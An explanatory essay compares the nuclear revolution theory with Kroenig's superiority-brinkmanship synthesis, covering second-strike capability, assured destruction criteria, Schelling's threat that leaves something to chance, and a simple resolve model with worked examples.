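# Does nuclear superiority give coercive leverage? The nuclear revolution and superiority-brinkmanship theories

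## What do the two theories disagree about?

A state has nuclear superiority when its nuclear forces are stronger than a rival's. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has exploded one in war since 1945, so arguments about the value of superiority mostly concern crises that stop short of nuclear war. In these crises, governments confront each other over a city, a border or an ally, and each must decide whether to hold firm or give way. Strategists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether the government with the stronger arsenal gets its way more often.

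The two theories disagree most sharply about whether, when two states can each destroy the other, it helps one of them in a dispute, such as one over West Berlin, to have more bombs or a way to stop some of the other's. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an American editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, disapprovingly described a theory, then gaining support, that if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it mattered little whether the Soviet Union could hit the United States with 5,000.

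The two theories disagree about whether nuclear superiority gives a state coercive leverage. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the best-known argument that it does not, as part of the theory of the nuclear revolution. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that it does, and later named his account the superiority-brinkmanship synthesis.

### The vocabulary

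A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker might destroy every airfield and missile silo on land and still lose its own cities to submarines it had failed to find. When two rivals both have this capability, they are in a condition of mutual vulnerability, also called mutual assured destruction or MAD. Retaliation does not have to be certain to restrain an attacker. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) thought a good chance of retaliation was enough, or even a belief that there was a good chance.

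Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces, such as its silos, submarine ports and bomber bases. (Strategists call attacks on cities countervalue.) States usually plan counterforce attacks for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm they would suffer in a nuclear war. Missile defences serve the same purpose. If a rival has ten missiles, each aimed at a different city, and a first strike destroys seven and interceptors stop two, the attacker loses one city instead of ten.

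Deterrence uses threats to prevent an action, while compellence uses threats to make an opponent change what it is doing. A warning that an invasion of an ally will bring a nuclear response is a deterrent threat. Once the invader's troops have landed, a threat meant to make them leave is a compellent one. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the word compellence in 1966 (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) and treated both kinds of threat as coercion. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, instead class deterrence as dissuasion and reserve the word coercion for compellence, which they consider much harder. In a crisis, governments may disagree about which is happening, because each may believe that it is defending the existing order. The review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts as saying that what one side considers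 "an innocent deterrent" may look to the other like "a pernicious compellent".

A state's stakes in a dispute are how much better off it would be winning than conceding. Its resolve is the highest risk of nuclear war it will accept rather than concede. Suppose two states claim the same island. The first has half a million citizens living there and the second wants it for a radar station, so the first has higher stakes. If the first would accept a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war rather than give up the island, and the second would accept no more than 1 per cent, the first also has more resolve.

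Authors do not always distinguish stakes from resolve. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019) discusses Kroenig's book on nuclear superiority, and in it the nuclear strategist Charles Glaser points out that "resolve" sometimes means the size of a state's interests and sometimes means its interests and power combined. If resolve just means stakes, someone who thinks that resolve decides crises has to deny that superiority does. But superiority could help produce resolve if resolve is a willingness to run risks, and Kroenig's theory depends on that possibility.

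### Three meanings of superiority

People who argue about superiority may mean any of three conditions, and a state can meet one without meeting the others.

The simplest form of nuclear superiority is having more warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, Russia about 4,400 and China about 620. By this count, the United States has roughly six times as many warheads as China and somewhat fewer than Russia.

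A second meaning of superiority is lower expected losses, where the state would suffer less in a nuclear war than its rival would. Expected losses depend partly on warhead numbers, since a larger force can hit more targets. They also depend on the accuracy of missiles, knowledge of where the rival keeps its weapons, the quality of defences, and how concentrated each country's people and industry are in a few cities. For example, suppose State A has 4,000 warheads and State B has 500, all on submarines that A cannot find. A's extra warheads would make a war worse for B but would not reduce A's own losses, because B could still fire all 500 of its warheads. If A's navy learned to find half of the submarines, A's expected losses would fall without any new warheads, though A would still be ruined.

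If A could find nearly all of B's submarines and shoot down whatever the rest launched, it would have a disarming advantage, meaning a real or believed ability to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's retaliation. This is an extreme form of damage limitation, but it also ends the two states' mutual vulnerability, because B no longer has a second-strike capability. The definition includes belief because governments act on what they expect. Brodie wrote of the threat of retaliation that "the prediction is more important than the fact", and the same is true of losing that threat. If B's leaders wrongly think their submarines are exposed, they face the same choices as leaders whose submarines really are.

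Evidence about one of these conditions may be of little use for understanding another. Glaser accepts, in his review for Goldgeier and colleagues, that if North Korea could reach the United States with a small number of warheads, an American ability to destroy most of them would improve the American position in a crisis. Ten explosions would be far worse than one, but a similar proportional reduction would not necessarily help against Russia, where the comparison might be between a thousand explosions and several hundred. In his book, Kroenig estimated the damage from Russian, Chinese and North Korean attacks on the United States and took the results as support for his hypothesis about force size. Glaser replied that only one of those three countries had an assured destruction capability by the standard definitions, so the estimates could not settle what happens between states that both have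 one.

The same caution applies to evidence against superiority. Suppose a state with twice as many warheads as its rival fails to frighten it, and the rival's submarines are safe throughout. That is a reason to doubt the value of having more warheads, but it is very weak evidence of how the rival would have behaved if it had believed its submarines could be found. Statistical studies have a related problem. Researchers can count warheads far more easily than they can estimate expected deaths, but a warhead count is a good proxy for expected losses only if the two rise and fall together.

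### The theories

Nuclear revolution theorists argue that no one can win a war between two states with second-strike capabilities. In an essay of the late 1980s, Jervis argued that neither superpower could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win one. Past some level of destruction, they think, a state with more weapons cannot hope for an outcome appreciably better than its rival's, and the extra weapons bring no political benefit. The outcome of a dispute then depends on how much each side cares and how much risk it will run, which usually favours the side defending the status quo. Kenneth Waltz held the same view. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his claim that unless some state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence, "force comparisons are irrelevant". Later scholars cite Jervis, Waltz and Glaser most for the theory, with Brodie and Schelling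 as its forerunners.

The superiority-brinkmanship synthesis is Kroenig's own theory. He accepts that nuclear crises are contests in risk-taking and that the more resolved side tends to win them. He adds that the military balance helps determine who is more resolved, since a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will tolerate a higher chance of one. The Stimson Center quotes the book's summary that a robust nuclear force "reduces a state's expected cost of a nuclear war" and so increases its resolve and bargaining leverage. Kroenig presents this as an argument for avoiding war, since he holds that a strong arsenal lets a state prevail in crises without fighting.

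The two theories disagree about pairs of states that can both retaliate massively. Kroenig holds that "meaningful variation" in the expected cost of war survives even there, and that leaders respond to it. Nuclear revolution theorists hold that it does not survive, or that no sane leader would act on it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much worse a very large nuclear attack is than a large one, a factual question on which there is no direct experience. The theories agree that superiority gives an advantage over a rival that cannot retaliate, and probably over one with a handful of missiles. Glaser regards it as ordinary bargaining theory, familiar long before Kroenig, that a state that would suffer less has an advantage, and he treats MAD as the extreme case in which the advantage vanishes because both sides would suffer about equally.

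Preble and Ruiz, critics of Kroenig, also deny that nuclear crises are bargaining scenarios at all. They argue that the purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter an attack on vital interests, and that a force large enough to retaliate does that whatever weapons the other side has. The relevance of who would suffer less in a nuclear war therefore depends on whether one sees a crisis as a negotiation in which each side can raise the danger.

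### The debate since 1946

In the first year after Hiroshima, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb, Brodie already distinguished numerical superiority from a disarming advantage. He assumed that the American monopoly would be short. He argued that if an aggressor had to fear retaliation, it would make "relatively little difference" that one power had more bombs or better defences than another. But a state that could use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation would find aggression more attractive, and he thought a concealed monopoly would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable.

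By the mid-1950s both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and American leaders had begun to doubt whether anyone would believe a threat of massive retaliation that invited a Soviet attack on American cities. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, spoke in a magazine interview of going "to the brink", and the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson mocked this as "brinkmanship". The word came to mean coercion by actions that raise a shared risk of nuclear war. Schelling developed the idea into a theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). According to *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, he thought that even a limited use of nuclear weapons should serve to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" rather than to win a battle.

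Jervis developed the case against superiority in the article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979–80) and the books *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He was arguing with his own government as much as with other scholars, since American planners kept seeking advantages that were worthless by his reasoning. *Just Like Yesterday?* quotes the historian of strategy Brendan Green as saying that the theory of the nuclear revolution "did not emerge as a theory at all". It began as a set of concepts for arguing about American nuclear policy, which scholars later assembled into a theory.

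The end of the Cold War left the United States in a much stronger position, and in 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that it had achieved nuclear primacy or was close to doing so. Kroenig published his theory in 2013 with a data set of 52 nuclear crisis dyads (pairs of opposed states), and reported that the superior side won more often. In the same issue of the journal *International Organization*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons did little for compellence. Kroenig's 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, reversed the title of Jervis's *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. In 2020 Green in one book, and Lieber and Press in another, attacked the theory of the nuclear revolution on different grounds, arguing that second-strike capabilities are less secure and less permanent than Jervis's school supposed.

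By then the argument had reached official policy. In 2023 a congressional commission that included Kroenig concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both" to face both Russia and China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Much recent academic work gives superiority a limited role, where earlier writers gave it a large one or none. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives it a "circumscribed role" in crises where one side can threaten a limited conventional victory. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, builds a game-theoretic model in which stronger nuclear forces clearly improve a state's security only under narrow circumstances. If those forces make striking first more attractive, they may win the state better terms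 in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, fault both camps for neglecting selection, meaning that states choose which crises to enter. They argue that nobody can predict the winner from the nuclear balance when a government could have stayed out of the crisis, but that the balance should matter when the threat came as a surprise.

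Artificial intelligence has revived discussion of the disarming advantage. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy described nuclear deterrence as a key check on what even a technologically dominant state can impose on its rivals. He said that if AI removed that check, the state with that AI could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce.

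## Why would superiority stop mattering once both sides can retaliate?

The theory of the nuclear revolution begins with the claim that, because of nuclear weapons, winning a war no longer keeps a country safe. Before 1945, an army that beat the enemy's army also protected the people behind it, so a government could lose many soldiers and still keep its cities out of the enemy's reach.

In 1946 Brodie disputed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's description of the atomic bomb as "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie thought this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. An attacker that destroyed its rival's cities and lost its own a day later would gain very little from striking first. Even a country that shot down nine of every ten bombers in a large atomic attack would lose its cities. Brodie concluded that no victory would be worth such losses, and that armed forces, whose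 chief purpose had been to win wars, now had to avert them.

Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that no country could win an all-out nuclear war by either of two standards. The first is that the country ends up better off than it was before the war. The second, weaker standard is that it ends up better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting. Britain and France met only the second in the Second World War, since Nazi domination would have been worse than the war.

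Another test American officials often used was whether the United States would end up better off than the Soviet Union. In 1968 Harold Brown, then secretary of the air force, told a Senate subcommittee that deterrence might fail if the Soviets expected to recover from a war several times faster than the Americans. Jervis called this "remarkably apolitical", because it compares one ruined country with another and ignores what they fought about. If a war over West Berlin killed 60 million Americans and 90 million Soviet citizens, the United States would have come out ahead by this test, but its government would still wish it had given up the city.

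Jervis's argument explains why a government would not choose an all-out nuclear war. It does not prove that superiority is useless in a crisis, where each side decides only how much risk of war to run. A leader might reasonably run a higher risk of losing 60 million people than of losing 90 million. Nuclear revolution theorists can rule this out only if they are right that, past some level of destruction, more damage makes no difference to a leader.

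Glaser defends that claim in Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019). He argues that destroying a country's largest cities, energy systems, ports and communications could cause its economy and society to collapse, and that a larger attack would add little further damage. Kroenig disputes this account of the damage. But if Glaser is right, extra warheads neither protect a state better nor let it threaten its rival with anything much worse, and the two sides' bargaining power depends on what each has at stake.

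### A special case of ordinary bargaining

Glaser points out that the result of any bargain depends on how much each side wants the thing in dispute and how much it can hurt the other. If two companies are fighting over a patent and a long lawsuit would bankrupt only one of them, the richer company can hold out for better terms. If the lawsuit would bankrupt both, the difference in their bank balances stops mattering, and the company that needs the patent more will probably hold out longer. Two mutually vulnerable states are like the companies that would both go bankrupt.

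The theory's conclusion about superiority therefore holds only while both sides can retaliate. Jervis allows for this exception in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, where he writes that only a first-strike capability could remove a state's fear of devastation. For rivalries without mutual vulnerability, Glaser points to a 2003 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which making the United States less vulnerable raises its resolve and improves the bargains it can expect. In the same model, however, a less vulnerable United States may press so much harder in crises that it becomes more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

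*Book Review Roundtable* is a set of essays on Jervis's 1989 book, introduced by Gavin. In one of them, Glaser concludes from the theory of the nuclear revolution that states should not pursue large counterforce and missile defence programmes, because these cannot protect them from assured retaliation. The theory does not settle whether the United States should pursue such programmes against North Korea.

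Glaser also distinguishes two reasons why a larger arsenal might not help. The damage to both countries might be about equal, or it might differ but be so great and so far outside experience that neither government would feel stronger or weaker as a result. He doubts that history can settle the second possibility, since leaders have almost never faced such a decision, and he expects people to rely on intuition and political judgment instead. His account of the evidence is fair, but it leaves the theory's central claim less certain than some of its supporters make it sound.

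### How much destruction is enough?

In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, adopted a standard for how much destruction the Defense Department thought sufficient. Under this standard, called assured destruction, American forces should still be able to destroy a set share of Soviet society after absorbing a Soviet first strike. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first set this share at 25 to 30 per cent of the population, killed by immediate effects, and two-thirds of industry. *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives the better-known criteria of 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry.

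The note summarises a book by two former officials of the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. That office estimated what a given number of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first hundred warheads would kill 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and the second hundred only another 6 per cent. Further warheads would achieve less and less for their cost. McNamara said in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* that 400 delivered weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

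These diminishing returns fit the theory well. But Enthoven and Smith described the criteria as a "judgment" by the secretary of defense, which the president and Congress accepted, and budget politics influenced the size of the force. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 because Congress would find the number acceptably large, and that he could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes the strategist William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, as calling assured destruction mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". The percentages are therefore good evidence of where American officials thought more destruction stopped being worth the money, but poor evidence of how much destruction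 Soviet leaders would have found intolerable.

Other estimates of how large a threat is enough to deter vary widely. Bundy, quoted in Boyd (2016), thought leaders would recognise in advance that a decision bringing "even one hydrogen bomb on one city" of their own country was a catastrophic blunder. Waltz thought the threat of one or two simple fission bombs on Moscow would have deterred the Soviet Union. Glaser estimates that a retaliator must be able to destroy between tens and a few hundred targets. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry calculated that retaliation required hitting 200 targets, and that existing Soviet missile forces could hit only 80.

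The choice of threshold determines which rivalries the theory covers. If North Korea could reliably hit one American city, that would be enough to make American superiority useless by Bundy's standard, but far too little by McNamara's. The theory is strongest where two states could each land several hundred warheads on the other, since that exceeds almost anyone's threshold.

However many warheads deterrence requires, only those that would survive an attack and reach their targets count. In the RAND Corporation paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter complained that American planners were confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. One old atomic bomb might destroy many jets and missiles on the ground, so even a large arsenal could fail to deter if it was exposed.

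According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, extra warheads make a state's retaliation more secure but do not help it win a dispute. Suppose 100 arriving warheads are enough for effective retaliation. To prevent it, a rival must destroy or block more than 90 per cent of the state's warheads if the state owns 1,000, and more than 95 per cent if it owns 2,000.

Glaser thinks superpowers can protect their ability to retaliate, because a rich state can easily afford nuclear weapons and can hide them or move them around. Austin Long, a nuclear policy analyst, objects in *Variable MADness* (2025) that this assumes both rivals have the money and technology to keep up with each other, and he doubts that the late Soviet Union did. If Long is right, mutual vulnerability can end, and superiority would then matter again.

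### How certain must retaliation be?

Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, and Waltz thought even a low probability was enough if the retaliation would be highly destructive. Waltz gave the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. Even if an American air strike had destroyed 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he argued, retaliation by the other 10 per cent would have been unacceptable to the United States.

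The historian Marc Trachtenberg, reviewing Waltz in The National Interest, agrees that this fear restrained the Americans but denies that it was decisive. They accepted a showdown even though Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said at the outset that it could well lead to general war. Trachtenberg thinks they would probably have invaded Cuba if the two governments had not reached a settlement, even though they believed some of the missiles there were ready to fire.

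Waltz may be right about most disputes but wrong about the gravest ones. A 5 per cent chance of losing 40 cities is an expected loss of two cities. Almost any government would give up a distant base to avoid that, but some would not give up their own independence. The more a state has at stake, the higher the chance of retaliation needed to deter it. If its counterforce weapons cut that chance from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, a state might well accept the risk to protect a vital interest when it would otherwise have refused.

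A government might not order retaliation over anything less than an attack on its own cities. Jervis follows Schelling in arguing that the danger comes mostly from a crisis getting out of control, which can happen even if neither side intends it.

### What the theory predicts

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Jervis listed what should follow if nuclear weapons have the influence that the theory gives them. With the additions of other writers, the main predictions are these:

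- Nuclear powers that can retaliate will not fight a nuclear war or a major conventional war with each other, because the losing side could still destroy the winner.
- They will have little reason to race for more arms, since extra weapons cannot bring victory. Allies and strategic territory should matter less to them too. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, says that nuclear weapons offer states security "at reasonable cost".
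- The side defending the status quo will have an edge. It usually values what it holds more than the challenger does, and the challenger has to make the first dangerous move. Defenders had this advantage before 1945 as well, but a stronger army could then overcome it.
- Crises will be rare, and stakes will decide them. Jervis expected outcomes to have no close relation to "either the nuclear or the conventional balance".

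The long peace between the superpowers fits the first prediction, but its cause is disputed. The political scientist John Mueller argues that nuclear weapons were not the reason for it, because modern conventional war was already terrible enough. He compares conventional and nuclear war to jumping from the fifth floor and from the fiftieth. Jervis replies that the Second World War destroyed the regimes that started it but not the Allies, so in a conventional war one side can at least hope to profit. Even if Jervis is right, the peace does not show whether superiority is useful, because it is also compatible with Kroenig's theory.

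Trachtenberg disputes that the defender has an edge. In 1939 neither Britain nor Germany wanted a war with the other, and each hoped that the other would back down over Poland. When both governments think they are entitled to stand firm, a rule that favours the defender can't be used to predict which will yield. He adds that if strong nerves win disputes, governments will learn to be stubborn and perhaps reckless. The review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* finds a similar tension within the theory, which predicts peace even though two states that compete by running risks make war more likely.

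The nuclear revolution theory predicts that the side with more at stake will win a crisis, whatever the nuclear balance. This is the prediction that Kroenig's theory most directly contradicts, so evidence about who wins crises is the most useful for choosing between the two theories.

### Description or advice?

Jervis knew that American planners were not following his theory. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* he blamed "conventionalization", the habit of applying pre-nuclear ideas to nuclear weapons. A planner who wants to destroy as many enemy missiles as possible is following a rule that made sense for tanks, but his country would still be open to devastation.

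This explanation turns a failed prediction into a criticism of the people who did not behave as predicted. In his reply to the essays that Gavin introduced, Jervis admitted a "significant tension" between describing what states do and prescribing what they should do. He had mentioned the problem in 1989 without dwelling on it, partly because he wanted to change American policy and thought that stressing decision-makers' rejection of the theory would weaken his case. He also acknowledged a question from James Schlesinger, a defence secretary in the 1970s, about why seeking superiority would be dangerous, and not just wasteful, if mutual vulnerability is so stable.

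Jervis defended the theory of the nuclear revolution by arguing that leaders bought weapons as if relative advantage mattered but conducted diplomacy in fear of absolute loss. If so, the theory describes crises better than it describes military budgets. That position is reasonable, but it is narrower than his list of predictions.

A harder problem for Jervis's argument is that leaders may believe the nuclear balance matters. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, told colleagues that the size of the Soviet retaliatory force would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. If a leader believes this, the balance can affect how he bargains even if Jervis is right about what a war would do. Jervis accepted a version of this point. He wrote that if American plans for limited nuclear strikes impressed Soviet leaders, the plans were politically useful,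 even if carrying them out would have led to disaster.

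## How can a state threaten a war that would destroy it?

Two states that can destroy each other still want to influence each other, but neither can plausibly threaten all-out war. Suppose the Soviet Union had threatened to bomb American cities unless American troops left West Berlin. American leaders would have known that carrying out the threat would destroy the Soviet Union, and that no Soviet government wanted West Berlin that much. They could have refused and expected nothing to happen. Strategists call this a credibility problem, because a threat has no effect on an opponent who doesn't believe it.

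Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that would never choose a nuclear war may still take a step that could lead to one. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott 2023) retells Schelling's analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the other may give in before either slips.

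This threat is easier to believe because a leader who would never accept certain destruction for West Berlin might accept a 1 per cent chance of it. If both leaders think this way, the crisis becomes a competition in risk-taking, and the side that will accept more danger gets its way.

Powell described a different answer to the credibility problem in *The strategy of limited retaliation*, a chapter of a 1990 book. A state deliberately does limited damage, for example by destroying one air base, and threatens to do more. It keeps control throughout, and its opponent gives in to avoid further damage, rather than because nobody has full control, as in brinkmanship.

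### Where does the risk come from?

Schelling wrote that the uncertainty "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control". Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), discussing Pauly and McDermott's article, report that he mentioned accidents, the actions of third parties and faults in government decision-making. Later writers have described several ways a crisis could get out of control.

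- **Accidents.** A warning system may report missiles that do not exist. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, points out that a government already at war is more likely to believe such a report. Leaders can raise the chance of an accident by putting forces on higher alert or moving them closer to the enemy.
- **Delegated authority.** A government may let commanders fire nuclear weapons without asking first, so that retaliation remains possible if an attack kills its leaders. Each extra person with this authority could misuse it. Even without such authority, officers can act on their own. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission.
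- **Local clashes.** Pilots sometimes "buzz" an enemy aircraft by flying dangerously close to it, which Schelling called "the purest real-life example I can think of" of his idea. In a longer war, one side might bomb communications that the other also uses to control its nuclear weapons. The other side might then fear losing its ability to retaliate.
- **Misread signals.** A leader who puts bombers on alert to look determined may seem to be preparing an attack.

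People also often misread accidents. Jervis observed that leaders tend to overestimate how united and well controlled an adversary is. If a Soviet officer fires without orders, American leaders may assume that Moscow ordered it, which makes the incident more dangerous. But the same habit weakens the threat beforehand because, as the political scientist Joshua Rovner points out in his contribution to Hymans and colleagues, leaders will not worry much about accidents if they think their adversary is too competent to have them.

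### How much risk is worth running?

Kroenig's 2013 article restates a simple model from Powell (2003). A crisis can end in three ways for a state, and each has a payoff, a number for how good or bad the state considers it. Winning is worth w, submitting is worth s, and disaster, meaning nuclear war, is worth d. Winning is better than zero, submitting is worse than zero, and disaster is much worse than submitting:

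w > 0 > s > d

Suppose the rival has just raised the danger, and the state must either submit or escalate in turn. If it submits, it gets s for certain. If it escalates, there is a probability r of nuclear war. In the best case for the state, the rival will give way as long as no war breaks out, so the state gets d with probability r and w with probability 1 − r. Escalating is at least as good as submitting if

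(1 − r)w + rd ≥ s

Solving for r gives

r ≤ (w − s) / (w − d)

The right-hand side is the state's resolve, the highest risk it will accept, which Kroenig calls R:

**R = (w − s) / (w − d)**

The top of the fraction is the state's stakes, and the bottom is the difference between winning and nuclear war.

Suppose winning is worth 10, submitting −10 and disaster −1,000. Then R is 20 divided by 1,010, or about 2 per cent. The state will submit if escalating would carry a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war, but it may escalate if the risk is 1 per cent. If the stakes double, so that winning is worth 20 and submitting −20, R is 40 divided by 1,020, or about 3.9 per cent.

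The example shows how R depends on the payoffs, but nobody can measure them, so 2 per cent is not an estimate of the risk that any real government would accept. The units do not matter, since multiplying all three numbers by ten leaves R unchanged. When disaster is far worse than submission, doubling the stakes nearly doubles the acceptable risk. Kroenig's theory changes d instead, because it holds that a superior state has less to lose in a war.

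The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the rival will definitely back down if no war occurs. Suppose the state in the first example sees only an even chance that the rival will back down, and plans to submit if it doesn't. The state's expected payoff without war is then zero, halfway between 10 and −10. It will escalate only if the risk of war is 1 per cent or less, half of its R.

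### Why doesn't the less resolved side give way at once?

Suppose the state in the first example, A, faces the state with doubled stakes, B, and both governments know that A will accept a risk of at most 2 per cent and B at most 3.9 per cent. B could take a step that left A facing a 3 per cent risk, and A would give in. Knowing this, A would concede immediately or avoid the dispute altogether, so there would be no crisis.

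Crises therefore require uncertainty about resolve, and Powell (1988) models them as bargaining in which each state is unsure how resolved the other is. Governments have good reason to be unsure, because the payoffs depend on what leaders care about, and a leader who is privately ready to back down has an incentive to look stubborn. Each side escalates partly to find out whether the other will back down.

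The contest is like an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The bidding rises until one side refuses to go higher, and the other side wins the prize. B needs only to run more risk than A will, even if that is less than the most B would accept. Unlike in an ordinary auction, where the loser keeps its money, both sides in a crisis, including the eventual loser, run the risk of war while the bidding goes on.

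These risks add up. Once a leader has survived one dangerous step, the risk already taken is no reason to refuse another. If A thinks before each step that B has an even chance of yielding, A could take ten steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. The total risk would be nearly 10 per cent, almost five times what A would have accepted in a single step.

Uncertainty also lets the less resolved side win by bluffing. Suppose A is less resolved than B but acts so boldly that B sees only a one-in-four chance that A will back down after B's next move. B plans to submit if A stands firm. B will then accept a risk of only about 1 per cent on that move, even though its R is 3.9 per cent. If the move would carry a 1.5 per cent risk, B submits instead.

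A bluff is dangerous for A too. To take a step that carries a 1.5 per cent risk, A would have to be about 75 per cent sure that B would yield. If A is wrong, it has run the risk and still has to submit. The model therefore predicts that the more resolved side will win more often but not always, so a few wins by the less resolved side would not refute it.

### Do leaders manipulate risk in this way?

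Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory leaves out the person who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. If two aircraft collide during a crisis, a nuclear war does not start until somebody orders it, and giving that order is as suicidal as it was before the collision. They would replace the slope in Schelling's analogy with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down and can still decide whether to jump or climb back up.

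Powell had noticed the same gap in 1985. He argued that if both sides' forces could survive an attack, neither would gain by striking first, so Schelling's threat relied on "a particular irrational act". Powell thought such an act implausible, which left accidents as almost the only source of chance. Pauly and McDermott think he underestimated how often people act on emotion. A humiliated leader might panic or want revenge, and an opponent who knows this has reason to be afraid even if the leader never loses control of the weapons.

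Trachtenberg made a related argument about the First World War, which strategists often treat as a war that nobody chose. He argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to control events in 1914 rather than losing control of them. Other historians dispute this account. If Trachtenberg is right, the best-known example of a war that got out of control resulted from a leader's choice.

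The formal model can accommodate much of this criticism, because the probability r can include the chance that a leader will order an attack in anger as well as the chance of a false alarm. Schelling also allowed for more human unpredictability than Pauly and McDermott suggest. Janice Gross Stein, a scholar of international conflict, quotes him in Hymans and colleagues as writing that "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves".

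Emotion poses a harder problem for the model because it can change the payoffs during a crisis. Suppose A's rival shoots down one of A's aircraft, and A's leader now feels that submission would be a humiliation worth −30 instead of −10. A's R rises from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent, so a step meant to frighten A has roughly doubled its resolve. Pauly and McDermott cite research suggesting that anger makes people more willing to take risks and fear makes them less willing, so the same threat could have either effect. Stein adds that leaders sometimes discover what they want only by making a choice. It would then be very hard to estimate anyone's R before a crisis.

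Rovner goes further and doubts that such threats work at all. A government that hints at accidents or insane leaders may only reveal that it is unwilling to make a clear threat. Rovner uses President Nixon to illustrate another drawback of pretending to be mad. Nixon's adversaries thought he was a calculating manipulator. If they had believed he was insane, they would have had little reason to give in, because they could not have trusted him to stop afterwards. Rovner also points out that leaders have never taken any of the supposed paths to nuclear war, perhaps because they are afraid of the weapons.

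Sechser and Fuhrmann also call deliberate risk-taking "the brinkmanship myth", because leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott reply that chance can be present even when leaders try to control it, and that the overall effect of psychology on coercion is still unclear. This reasonably defends the idea that crises are risky, but it does not show that leaders increase the risk on purpose.

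Kroenig's theory may not require leaders to act recklessly. In one of Powell's models, simply being in a crisis creates a risk of war that grows as the crisis continues. If real crises work this way, the side with the lower R will give up first. This version of the theory requires only that leaders notice the danger and that it affects how long they hold out.

Pauly and McDermott also criticise Kroenig's use of Schelling's analogy. They compare his superior state to a climber who tries to cut the rope between two climbers before pushing the other off the cliff. If the cut succeeds, there is no need for brinkmanship, but the knife may be too blunt, or the other climber may see it and act first. This is a good objection to relying on a disarming attack, but a weaker one to Kroenig's claim that a state can gain leverage just by expecting to suffer less, which does not require such an attack.

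### Does using more force raise the risk?

In the simple model, a state escalates only to increase the danger, but real military moves can also help it win. If an army seizes a disputed town, its government no longer has to frighten the other side into handing the town over.

Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, notes that standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, largely because they assume it away. In his revised model, bringing more force to bear makes a state more likely to prevail if events stay under control, but also makes events more likely to get out of control.

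Suppose A has the payoffs from the first example and can send either a small force or a large one. If A loses the fighting, the result is as bad for it as submitting.

| Option | Chance of winning if no nuclear war occurs | Risk of nuclear war | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | None | None | −10 |
| Small force | 40% | 0.3% | about −5.0 |
| Large force | 80% | 1% | about −4.1 |
| Large force, higher risk | 80% | 1.5% | about −9.1 |

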